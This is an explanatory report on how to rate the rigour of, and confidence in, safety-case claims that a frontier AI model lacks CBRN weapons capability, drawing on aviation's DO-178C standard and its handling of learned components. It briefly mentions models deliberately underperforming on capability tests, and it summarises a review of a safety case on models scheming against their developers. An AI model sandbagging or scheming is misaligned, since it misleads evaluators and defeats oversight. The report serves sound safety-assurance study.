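# Assurance levels and confidence ratings for claims that a frontier AI model lacks CBRN weapons capability

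## What is being rated, and the two kinds of rating

A capability-absence claim is a statement that an AI model lacks a particular dangerous ability. A typical claim is that a model gives someone with basic biology training no material help in making a known biological weapon. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, consider such claims about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons when they decide whether to release a model and how strong its safeguards should be.

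A developer that puts "we are confident" in front of the biology claim might mean that it put a lot of effort into checking the claim, with many testers, months of work and reviewers from outside the company, or that the claim is very probably true. Engineers in older safety-critical fields use separate terms for these. An assurance level is a grade of rigour, which they set beforehand according to the worst consequence of failure. A confidence rating expresses, in numbers or words, how strongly the evidence supports the claim. Both need something specific to rate, and "we tested it and it seemed fine" is too vague.

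### The argument under the claim

These claims are usually made in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where reviewers presume a system is unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise. In an illustrative sketch, the paper sets the limit for "safe enough" at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which deals with cyberattacks, gives no number, on the ground that nobody can yet evaluate such thresholds reliably. For weapons claims, giving no number seems more honest, since it is hard to see how a score on a biology test would convert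 into a yearly probability of mass death.

A safety case contains claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world that is either true or false. Evidence is what somebody observed or measured, such as a test result or an expert's opinion. An argument is the inference from evidence to a claim, or from several narrow claims to a broad one. The biology claim is too broad to check directly, so a developer would break it into narrower claims, one for each route to a weapon. The developer would then replace each of those with something testable, for instance that the model scores below a trained technician on a certain set of laboratory questions. These steps assume that the list of routes is complete and that the questions fairly represent the real work. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if upheld, would invalidate one of these steps. For example, the questions might test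 recall, while the hard part of the work is fixing an experiment that has gone wrong.

An argument that the model simply lacks the ability is an inability argument. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give its standard structure. Applied to the biology claim, and slightly condensed, it goes like this:

1. A red team, people whose job is to think like attackers, lists the ways in which a person with basic training could use the model towards a known weapon if nothing restricted the model.
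2. The red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins. A model that cannot do them should be unable to help with the real thing either.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after serious elicitation, the work of drawing out its full ability. Testers might, for example, train it further on human demonstrations of those very tasks.
4. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, and real attackers will not think of something important that the red team missed.

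Steps 2 and 4 look especially fragile. Clymer and colleagues give scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development as one example of a proxy task, but a model that scores 49% could still be dangerous. They also concede that a red team will miss some strategies. Their remedy is a margin of safety, in which the developer shows that the model also fails much easier versions of the task, so that a new strategy found after release is unlikely to make it succeed at the original one.

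None of the four steps relies on safeguards, the measures that stop a capable model from giving dangerous help, such as refusals, classifiers that screen its answers, and limits on who gets access. Goemans and colleagues describe inability as a system not being capable of something "even absent any safeguards", and they call the argument that it is not capable given the safeguards "control". Clymer and colleagues illustrate the difference with two robbers who fail to steal a diamond, one because he is an infant and the other because he is in jail. The difference matters if thieves copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or the developer publishes them, because an inability argument should still hold but most arguments from safeguards will not.

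Not every paper draws the line there. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a 2026 paper, groups systems that cannot cause serious harm, however they are modified, with systems trained to refuse. But refusal belongs with the safeguards, because a model that refuses may still have the knowledge it withholds, and further training or a well-chosen prompt may bring it out.

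### Help compared with what

"Material help" in the biology claim implies a comparison. The technical word is uplift: the increase in a person's chance of success with the model over what other available tools would give. As a formula,

uplift = P(success with the model and other tools) − P(success with the other tools alone).

Suppose a novice with a search engine and a library would succeed one time in a thousand, and the model raises this to four in a thousand. The uplift can be described as three in a thousand or as a fourfold increase, and the two descriptions give rather different impressions of the same model.

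Developers use this comparison to define capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold as "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) treats uplift as "material" only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

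Other organizations use "uplift" more loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while the UK government's AI institute means gains by bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. "No uplift" could therefore be true in one sense and false in another, so a usable claim has to name the person, the task and the alternative tools.

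The result can depend on the choice of alternative. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). These tasks were done at a computer, so the figure does not carry over directly to laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly managed the laboratory protocol. That left little room for any model to show an effect, so a finding of "no uplift" on a task like that would reflect how easy the task was.

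*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built in, so a control group with "only the internet" may still be getting AI help. If "beyond other publicly available tools" is taken literally, a model that is just as dangerous as one already public adds nothing, and its developer could truthfully claim no uplift.

### A level before the work, a rating after it

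Aviation authorities judge airborne software by the DO-178C standard, which has five levels, from A down to E. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains that the level depends on the maximum severity of a failure. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how independent the checkers must be from the people whose work they check. The level and its requirements are set during planning, possibly before there is any finished software to have confidence in.

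The vocabulary makes the two ratings easy to confuse. A report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, quotes the purpose of DO-178C as producing software that performs its function "with a level of confidence in safety" that meets the airworthiness rules. In *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Graydon attributes the overlap to the fact that such levels serve several purposes. A level specifies how much confidence people need and what evidence they must produce, so it also roughly indicates how much confidence they have. Graydon describes a scheme by the safety researcher Rob Weaver that separates the two. Developers first set a target for the top claim according to severity, then work down, giving each supporting claim its own target. Once they have the evidence, they work back up and determine the level of confidence each piece actually provides, which can differ from the target.

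A confidence rating expresses a degree of belief in a claim. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats it as a subjective probability, which an assessor may give as a number or as "low", "medium" or "high". This can be confusing when the claim already contains a probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun tomorrow and whose past forecasts of sun have been right 19 times out of 20. That 95% record describes how far to trust the forecast, and it would still be a separate number if the forecast were "a 70% chance of sun".

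Confidence also depends on how strong the claim is. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes an assessor who is 90% confident that a system meets level 3 on a four-level industrial scale. With some extra modelling, the same assessor might be 99% confident that the system is better than level 2. A developer could likewise be fairly sure that a model does not help a complete beginner but much less sure that it does not help a graduate student.

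Suppose a developer in a hurry supports the biology claim with one multiple-choice test, which the team that built the model ran over two afternoons with no attempt at elicitation. The model did badly on the test. The claim has the highest assurance level, because the worst consequence of its being false is a great many deaths, but it deserves low confidence because the evidence is weak. A claim can also have the lowest level and deserve high confidence. For example, ten minutes of looking would make anyone nearly certain that a seat-back screen lists its films in alphabetical order. Doing all the work that the high level calls for would not guarantee a good confidence rating for the biology claim, because a large and careful trial can still produce ambiguous results.

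Something close to the first case has happened with a published safety case about a different danger. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on six reviewers who spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers found no analysis of how much rigour the claim needed, so they did their own and concluded that the stakes were high. Much of the argument depends on the premise that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do it. The reviewers found little more than a short analogy to support this premise.

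The reviewers offered two counterexamples. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024, and a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike crash exceeds it, and one exception is enough to refute a premise that something "cannot" happen. The counterexamples don't show that the model could cause a disaster by scheming. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the document in a release decision or meant it as research, which may excuse part of the gap.

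Frontier AI has no counterpart to DO-178C, as Barrett and colleagues point out, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. They could do without levels. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) describes assessing the strength of the knowledge directly in the safety case, whereas other approaches assign rigour by a prescribed scheme. That would avoid confusion between the two ratings, but it would also remove a useful discipline, because developers find it harder to lower a requirement after disappointing results if they set it beforehand.

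### Why an absence is harder to show

Conventional software comes with a specification, a written account of what it should do. The specification contains a finite list of requirements, and checkers can trace each one to the code that fulfils it. Even a perfect check establishes only that the program meets its specification, as Bloomfield and Rushby stress, and the specification may be wrong.

The biology claim has no such list. To show that a model cannot help, a developer has to exclude every combination of person, way of asking and set of tools, including those that nobody has invented yet, whereas a single successful combination is enough to show that it can. Clymer and colleagues add that a model's performance may understate its ability, because careful prompting sometimes raises performance a great deal and a more advanced model might deliberately underperform.

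When a model fails a capability test, the failure is evidence that it lacks the capability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a capable model would have been to pass. Suppose an assessor starts out 50% confident that a model lacks the capability, and that a model without it always fails the test. If elicitation was so poor that a capable model would also fail 80% of the time, a failure raises the assessor's confidence only to about 56%. If a capable model would fail just 5% of the time, confidence rises to about 95%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly argues that failing to find danger counts as evidence only if there are positive reasons to trust the search, such as a red team with the skill and incentive to succeed. For dangerous biology, the 5% or 80% figure is a guess, because testers rarely have a model they know to be capable against which to calibrate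 the test.

Aviation engineers also have to show that something is absent, because an airliner's software must be almost free of catastrophic faults. The tolerable rate is about one critical failure in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take around 115,000 years to establish it. Engineers can reach the required confidence because they understand almost completely how the system works, which gives them strong grounds for confidence before testing starts. Developers of frontier models lack this understanding. Buhl and colleagues describe these systems as "not mechanistically understood", and a model's knowledge of pathogens comes from its training data, not from a written requirement. Developers therefore have to rely much more on testing, which is not sufficient by itself even in aviation.

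Some developers have already reached this limit. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for that report, says that several companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help does not demonstrate it, but these companies could no longer base their case on inability and had to rely on the safeguards instead.

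## How aviation sets a software assurance level and what the level shows

To choose an assurance level in aviation, engineers first work out what could go wrong with the airplane and how badly that could hurt people. They consider the software last. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out this procedure for large airplanes. Manufacturers may use another method, but they must still show that the airplane meets the underlying safety rule.

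### From a failure to a probability target

Engineers begin by listing the airplane's functions. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working, worked incorrectly or activated at the wrong time, taking into account the phase of flight and outside conditions such as lightning. Each answer is a failure condition. A single piece of equipment can have several failure conditions, which engineers classify separately. For example, thrust reversers direct an engine's thrust forward to slow the airplane after landing. If one fails to open on a long, dry runway, the pilots brake harder, but the airplane may crash if one opens in flight.

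The outside events in this analysis, such as lightning, do not include sabotage or other deliberate acts. This matters to anyone who wants to copy the procedure for the biology claim, because that claim is almost entirely about deliberate acts, and an attacker, unlike lightning, looks for the weakest point in a design.

The engineers then put each condition into one of five classes according to its effects. The class determines how often the condition may occur.

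| Class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the pilots | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
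| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

"Multiple" means two or more, so a crash that kills two people and one that kills 500 are in the same class. Practically every CBRN weapon would be catastrophic on this scale, so the classes would not help a developer rank dangerous abilities.

Engineers calculate the probability as an average over the whole life of an airplane type, dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur by the total hours that all airplanes of that type will fly. For the two strictest targets, the FAA takes "about" to allow a factor of three, so a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour could still meet the target for catastrophic conditions.

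The rule also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic condition, with narrow exceptions such as a physically implausible failure. If experience shows that a catastrophic condition does occur, a calculation that puts its probability below 10⁻⁹ will not satisfy the rule.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The catastrophic target goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to FAA, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance document, starts from the same historical figure. The British regulators then estimated roughly that the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of these accidents, and decided that a new airplane should do no worse:

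10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system-related catastrophes together.

To check an airplane against that limit, somebody would have had to analyze every catastrophic condition and add up the probabilities. The regulators considered this onerous and somewhat impractical. They assumed instead that an airplane has no more than 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition.

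The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour combines a historical rate, a rough estimate and a convenient round number, and it is less strict than it sounds. Suppose 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A catastrophic failure condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that fleet. If the type had 100 such conditions, the fleet would have about nine catastrophes on average. Real airplanes presumably do better because most conditions are well below the limit. The FAA says that its numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because airplanes designed using them, along with fail-safe principles and engineering judgment, have proved acceptably safe in service.

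Regulators could start the derivation only because enough airplanes had already crashed to establish a crash rate. Nobody has a comparable record of attacks with AI-assisted weapons, so a yearly limit on such attacks would need another basis.

### From the target to a level

Engineers can take failure rates for parts such as valves and wires from tests and service, and combine them to see whether the system meets its target. They cannot do this for software, because software doesn't wear out and every copy contains the same mistakes, which cause failures whenever certain inputs trigger them.

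Engineers traditionally found design mistakes in simple systems through exhaustive testing and inspection. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can determine all the states a system might enter. Manufacturers instead use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to establish with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

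Under ARP4754, a set of guidelines from the engineering society SAE International, manufacturers assign an assurance level to each aircraft function, then to the software and electronic hardware that carry it out. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that the five classes of failure condition correspond to five software levels: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect.

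ARP4754 also allows lower levels for independent parts that can cause a condition only by failing together. Suppose that a thrust reverser opening in flight would bring the airplane down. For it to open, the control software has to command it wrongly, and a separate electronic lock, which should release only when the wheels are on the ground, has to release as well. The manufacturer may then develop one part to Level A and the other to Level C, or both to Level B. If one of the parts could also do serious harm by itself, it may need a higher level.

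Sharing is acceptable only if the two parts have no common cause of failure. If both parts read the same faulty wheel sensor, or their teams worked from the same mistaken definition of "on the ground", one error could defeat both. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It expects the manufacturer to look for shared errors in specification, design, manufacture, installation and maintenance.

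### The work each level requires

The software's level determines which DO-178C objectives the developer has to meet. In *AC 20-115D*, the FAA accepts the standard as a means of getting software approved, and expects developers who use it to satisfy every objective for their level. The totals below are from the standard's annex tables, and "with independence" means that someone other than the author has to do the checking.

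| Level | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision, and modified condition/decision |
| B | 69 | 18 | Statement and decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study that FAA published, goes through the standard level by level and confirms the steps between the upper levels. Moving from C to B adds seven objectives: three about compatibility with the target computer, three about whether reviewers can verify the work, and one for decision coverage. Level B also requires independence for the decision coverage objective and 12 existing ones, which raises the number of objectives requiring independence from 5 to 18. Level A adds only two objectives and requires independence for more of the existing ones.

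At Level D, the developer must show that the software's high-level requirements match the aircraft system's needs and that the finished program meets those requirements. Holloway (2015) points out in *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain* that this evidence need not include the source code. Level C also covers the source code, more detailed requirements, and written standards for design and coding, so the largest increase in the number of objectives is between D and C. Levels B and A mostly add stricter checks on work that Level C already requires.

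Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. Suppose the reverser software should open the reverser if the pilot has pulled the lever *and* the wheels are on the ground. The programmer has typed "or" where it should be "and", so pulling the lever in flight would open it. Four tests are possible:

| Test | Lever pulled? | Wheels on ground? | Correct result | Result from the faulty program |
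|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Opens | Opens |
| 2 | No | No | Stays shut | Stays shut |
| 3 | Yes | No | Stays shut | Opens |
| 4 | No | Yes | Stays shut | Opens |

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Test 1 alone does that, and the faulty program passes. Decision coverage requires the whole decision to come out both true and false. Tests 1 and 2 achieve that, and the program still passes. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the result while the other stays fixed. In a correct program, tests 1 and 3 show this for the wheels, and tests 1 and 4 show it for the lever. In the faulty program, the developer would need tests 2, 3 and 4. Either way, the developer has to run test 3, which reveals the mistake.

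MC/DC is less thorough than testing every combination of conditions, but it requires far fewer tests. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests under MC/DC, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

Level A's other new objective is to verify any instructions the compiler adds that correspond to nothing in the source code. A compiler is the program that translates source code into instructions for the computer, and it sometimes adds instructions of this kind, which the developer has to check.

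Even complete test coverage will not reveal a missing requirement. If the requirements had omitted the wheels, the program would check only the lever. The tests could cover that program completely, and the reverser would still open in flight.

### The argument behind a level

Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* prints a table with a failure rate beside each level. These rates are targets for failure conditions, though a reader could easily conclude that software developed to Level A fails less than once in a billion hours. DO-178C warns that developing software to a level does not give it a failure rate, and testing alone could not establish one either.

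Graydon and Holloway observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that none of the objectives measures how the software contributes to the safety of the aircraft, or even how correct the software is. Each concerns something an assessor can check, such as whether anybody reviewed the requirements.

DO-178C gives hardly any reasons why satisfying its objectives should make anyone confident that the software is safe. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct this unstated argument. They kept to the standard's wording, avoided guessing, and did not judge the argument until they had written it all down.

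For Level D, the conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. It has two main premises:

1. The high-level software requirements correctly develop the system requirements, which say what the aircraft needs the software to do.
2. The finished program satisfies those high-level requirements.

A second argument supports confidence in the first. It covers the quality of the planning, the checks on test results, record-keeping, version control, and the developer's dealings with the regulator. Everything Level A adds belongs to this second argument. The standard requires stronger grounds for believing that Level A software is correct, but its idea of what makes software safe stays the same.

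Both premises are about correctness, while the conclusion is about safety. Holloway and Graydon think the step from correctness to safety is justified in aviation, but only because a separate safety process determines the requirements and the level before the software work begins. If the requirements include everything needed for safety, software that meets them will be safe. The developers must also report any requirements they add, so that the safety engineers can check them. But no objective directly requires the developers to show that the software requirements are complete.

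Whether the level is appropriate also depends on the safety process. If the process assigns Level D to software that could cause a crash, critical errors are more likely to go undetected. If it assigns Level A to software that could do only minor harm, the developer wastes money.

Holloway and Graydon had more trouble with the warrants, the reasons why a set of premises is enough to support a conclusion. For the first premise at Level D, the developer has to show that the high-level requirements are accurate and consistent, comply with the system requirements, and can be traced back to them. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation in the standard or its supporting documents of why these checks are enough for Level D when Level C needs three more. The only warrant they could write was that the checks are sufficient for Level D, which restates what needs explaining.

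The people who wrote the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they disagreed about why, and disagreed even more about which objectives belong at which level. Holloway and Graydon still found the main arguments generally adequate in the abstract, but thought that judging the supporting arguments would require the details of an actual project.

The missing reasons matter a great deal to anyone who wants to adapt the standard, though they may matter little while engineers keep building the kinds of software it was written for. Holloway notes that without them it is hard to know which evidence is important and what could be dropped without harm. An AI developer could copy the idea of doing more checking where the stakes are higher, but it would be guessing if it copied the 71 objectives or picked out the 20 that seem to apply to a language model.

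### A wrong assumption about pilots

For the Boeing 737 MAX, the separate safety process got the classification wrong. The plane's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a function in the flight control computer. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

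The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's hazard classification for MCAS in a September 2019 report on the assumptions behind safety assessments. Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognize the movement, counter it with the control column and trim the airplane back to balance without exceptional skill.

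Boeing tested this in a simulator, but its engineers made the stabilizer move without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement in reality. In the accident airplanes, that fault also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, along with warnings about airspeed and altitude. Unlike the pilots in the simulator, the accident crews had to deal with several problems at once, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

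A major failure condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours and ordinarily requires Level C software. A catastrophic classification would have lowered the limit to once in a billion hours and required Level A software. Level A probably wouldn't have prevented the crashes, because MCAS met its requirements, and Level A work would have checked even more carefully that it did. The software may have had a higher level than C anyway, because the same computer ran the autopilot.

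The classification did more damage through its effect on the design. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, the rule against single failures should have prevented the design from relying on one sensor. In their 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's accident investigators also found that the "major" classification meant Boeing did not have to do a more rigorous analysis of how MCAS could fail.

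The US Congress responded in 2020 with an aircraft certification law that told manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times clearly, and the FAA revised its guidance partly to carry out that instruction. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to handle a failure should now verify that the airplane gives the warning, that pilots will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. The guidance still says that nobody can usefully calculate the probability of pilot error. If the warning is recognizable and the workload isn't excessive, the analysis may assume that the pilot responds successfully. This treats an uncertain judgment about pilots as certain, and if the judgment is wrong, the whole failure condition can be given too low a severity class.

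### How far the safety record supports the levels

The best defense of the levels is that airliners are very safe. In a 2013 paper reprinted in Holloway and Graydon's report, Holloway called the evidence for the standard's success "quite strong". After about two decades of use, nobody had attributed a fatal airliner accident to a software error. Software systems that warn pilots of rising ground had also nearly eliminated crashes in which a working airplane flies into terrain, once among the most common kinds.

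Holloway wrote this before the 737 MAX crashes. Whether the crashes refute him depends on what counts as a software error. MCAS followed its requirements, so a defender of DO-178C could blame the safety process and not count the crashes against the software standard. That reading is generous, but it is consistent with what the standard is meant to do.

A good safety record also doesn't show that the standard produced it. Graydon and Holloway suggest that careful developers might both follow the standard and build safe software, in which case the safety would come mostly from their care. Nobody has properly measured the correlation between following the standard and safety, and doing so would be difficult. Very rare failures only show up over an enormous number of flight hours, the standard has changed over the years, and there are anecdotes of assessors applying it leniently. The levels have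 also always been used alongside fail-safe design, trained pilots and regular maintenance, so it is hard to say how much the levels contributed to the record.

A standard that worked for earlier aircraft might work less well for more complex, connected or autonomous software, and especially for components that learn from data. Graydon and Holloway describe relying on an unproven standard as an experiment in which developers build the software and only later find out whether it is safe. They will not learn whether the standard affected the software's safety unless someone collects the right data in the meantime.

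The standard might also help in ways that have little to do with its objectives. At a workshop that Graydon and Holloway organized, participants discussed whether developers learn good practice from it, whether it keeps out incompetent companies, and whether it gives regulators leverage to demand a safer design. Several thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. If they are right, an AI developer could adopt every objective and still lack much of what has kept airliners safe, including a regulator who can refuse to approve the product.

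## How aviation treats components that learn from data

DO-178C assumes that programmers write an airplane's software to satisfy requirements that engineers have already written down. A neural network's behavior instead depends on its weights, a long list of numbers that the program uses to repeatedly multiply and add its inputs. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. A part of a system that gets its behavior from training data rather than written requirements is called a learned component.

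Aircraft manufacturers want learned components for tasks that are hard to reduce to rules, such as spotting another aircraft in a camera image. They also want to save memory, because a small network can replace a very large table of precalculated answers. Regulators in Europe and the United States have worked on these components for several years, but what they have accepted so far is modest.

### Where the usual checks fail

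The first difficulty is writing the requirements. An engineer can specify that a thrust reverser shall stay shut in flight, but nobody can fully describe what a runway looks like in every light and weather, so a network has to learn to recognize runways from pictures. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that the intended behavior then comes from training rather than from "shall" statements. A missing requirement becomes a gap in the training data, such as a lack of snow-covered runways, which reviewers may find harder to notice than a missing line in a document.

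Reviewers normally trace each line of code back to a requirement. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) assumes that this is practically impossible for a network's weights, because no single weight has a function that a person could name. DO-178C lets developers keep numbers in separate data files if they verify all the behavior that results from those numbers, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network.

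Structural coverage fails in a less obvious way. The conventional program for the thrust reverser has a branch, which opens the reverser only if the pilot has pulled the lever and the wheels are on the ground. Suppose that a single artificial neuron, the smallest possible network, does the same job. It receives a 1 or a 0 for the lever and for the wheels, and calculates

score = 10 × lever + 10 × wheels − 15

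signal = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The signal is always between 0 and 1, and a signal above 0.5 opens the reverser. The numbers 10, 10 and −15 come from training. If training had gone wrong and produced −5 instead of −15, the neuron would open the reverser when either condition was true, the same mistake a programmer would make by typing "or" instead of "and".

| Test | Lever pulled? | Wheels on ground? | Signal with −15 (correct) | Signal with −5 (faulty) |
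|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 0.99, opens | 1.00, opens |
| 2 | No | No | 0.00, stays shut | 0.01, stays shut |
| 3 | Yes | No | 0.01, stays shut | 0.99, opens |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.01, stays shut | 0.99, opens |

The neuron's code is two lines of arithmetic with no decisions, so test 1 alone achieves full coverage, even by the Level A measure, MC/DC. The faulty neuron passes that test. Putting the comparison with 0.5 into the code would add one decision, but tests 1 and 2 would cover it, and the faulty neuron would pass both. In the branching program, MC/DC requires the developer to run test 3, which reveals the mistake. It doesn't require test 3 for the neuron, because the neuron's mistake is in a number and its code is correct.

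Because larger networks mostly repeat the same arithmetic, a few tests can run all of their code. Dmitriev and colleagues quote an experiment in which "a single randomly picked test input was able to achieve 100% code coverage". With two yes-or-no inputs, a tester can run all four combinations, and an engineer can see what the −15 is for. A network with ten inputs that each take 100 values has 10²⁰ combinations, too many to run, and an engineer cannot tell what its weights are for by reading them.

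Even so, Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network can meet every DO-178C objective for Level D. Engineers write the high-level requirements in ordinary language, train the network to satisfy them, and treat the trained network as the detailed design that programmers turn into code. Traceability fails at the detailed design, but the objectives for that stage begin only at Level C. Testing against the high-level requirements works as well for a network as for conventional software. A network can therefore be approved at Level D without anyone examining or explaining its inner workings, because Level D covers software whose failure would do little harm.

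### What EASA asks for instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved the checking from the code to the training, an approach it calls learning assurance. This extends development assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors, to the process of learning from data. The resulting component should meet its requirements, cope with small disturbances, and perform well on inputs that were not in its training data (generalization).

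Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's needs to detailed requirements and code, then up the right side, testing each stage against the one opposite. For learned components EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the process, it goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component and define its operating domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work.
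2. They collect data that represent this domain, check the data for errors and gaps, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train the network and measure its performance on data it has not seen.
4. They transfer the finished network to the aircraft's computer, which may use different hardware and a different programming language, and show that the transfer has not made it behave worse.
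5. They test the component within the complete system, against the requirements they started from.

Developers must also record how they produced each version of the network, from the raw data to the final weights. This replaces some of the lost traceability, because an investigator who can't trace a wrong answer to a line of code might still trace it to a batch of mislabeled pictures.

In step 3 EASA also wants quantified generalization bounds, which are limits on how much worse the network could perform in service than in testing. Statisticians have a simple bound for a fixed network and n independent test cases. With 95% confidence,

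true error rate ≤ error rate in the test + √(ln 20 / 2n).

If a network gets 2% of 10,000 cases wrong, the last term is about 1.2%, so its true error rate is at most about 3.2%. Shrinking that margin to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million cases. The bound holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the inputs the network will receive in service, so a bound from tests on summer runways would not apply to winter ones, however many tests were run. Developers can supplement the bound with a theoretical analysis of the network, but how to do this in practice is still partly a research question, and EASA has managed a project on it.

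Even with all this, EASA will not yet accept a learned component at Level A or B, and a developer can't get around that by doing more of the work EASA already asks for. EASA also limits the first approvals to networks whose training ends before they go into service, and it refuses to lower a component's level merely because the component is part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute these limits to a lack of operating experience and of accepted assurance techniques.

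### One case at a time in the United States

The FAA started with individual products. A company that wants approval for something the rules do not cover can negotiate an "issue paper", a document that records how it will show compliance in that one case. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. Its first approvals are only for learned AI.

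Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, took this route with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Altitude affects fuel use, and conventional software can already find a good one, but this takes a lot of computation. In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), a Collins engineer explains that the network offered no new capability and that the aim was "to test the certification path itself". This took more than a year of work with the FAA.

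Collins and the FAA classified the function as Level D because the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. The company gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and procedure, along with test results showing that the network met its requirements. Collins and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper that records it. The FAA did not relax the requirements for the network, even though it was only a small part of a larger program.

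Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, think the project shows that machine learning can be certified with existing processes. That is fair for this case, but Collins had chosen about the easiest one available. The low assurance level also depends on the pilot noticing a bad suggestion, which is the kind of assumption that failed for the 737 MAX. EASA (2026) warned aviation authorities in September that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

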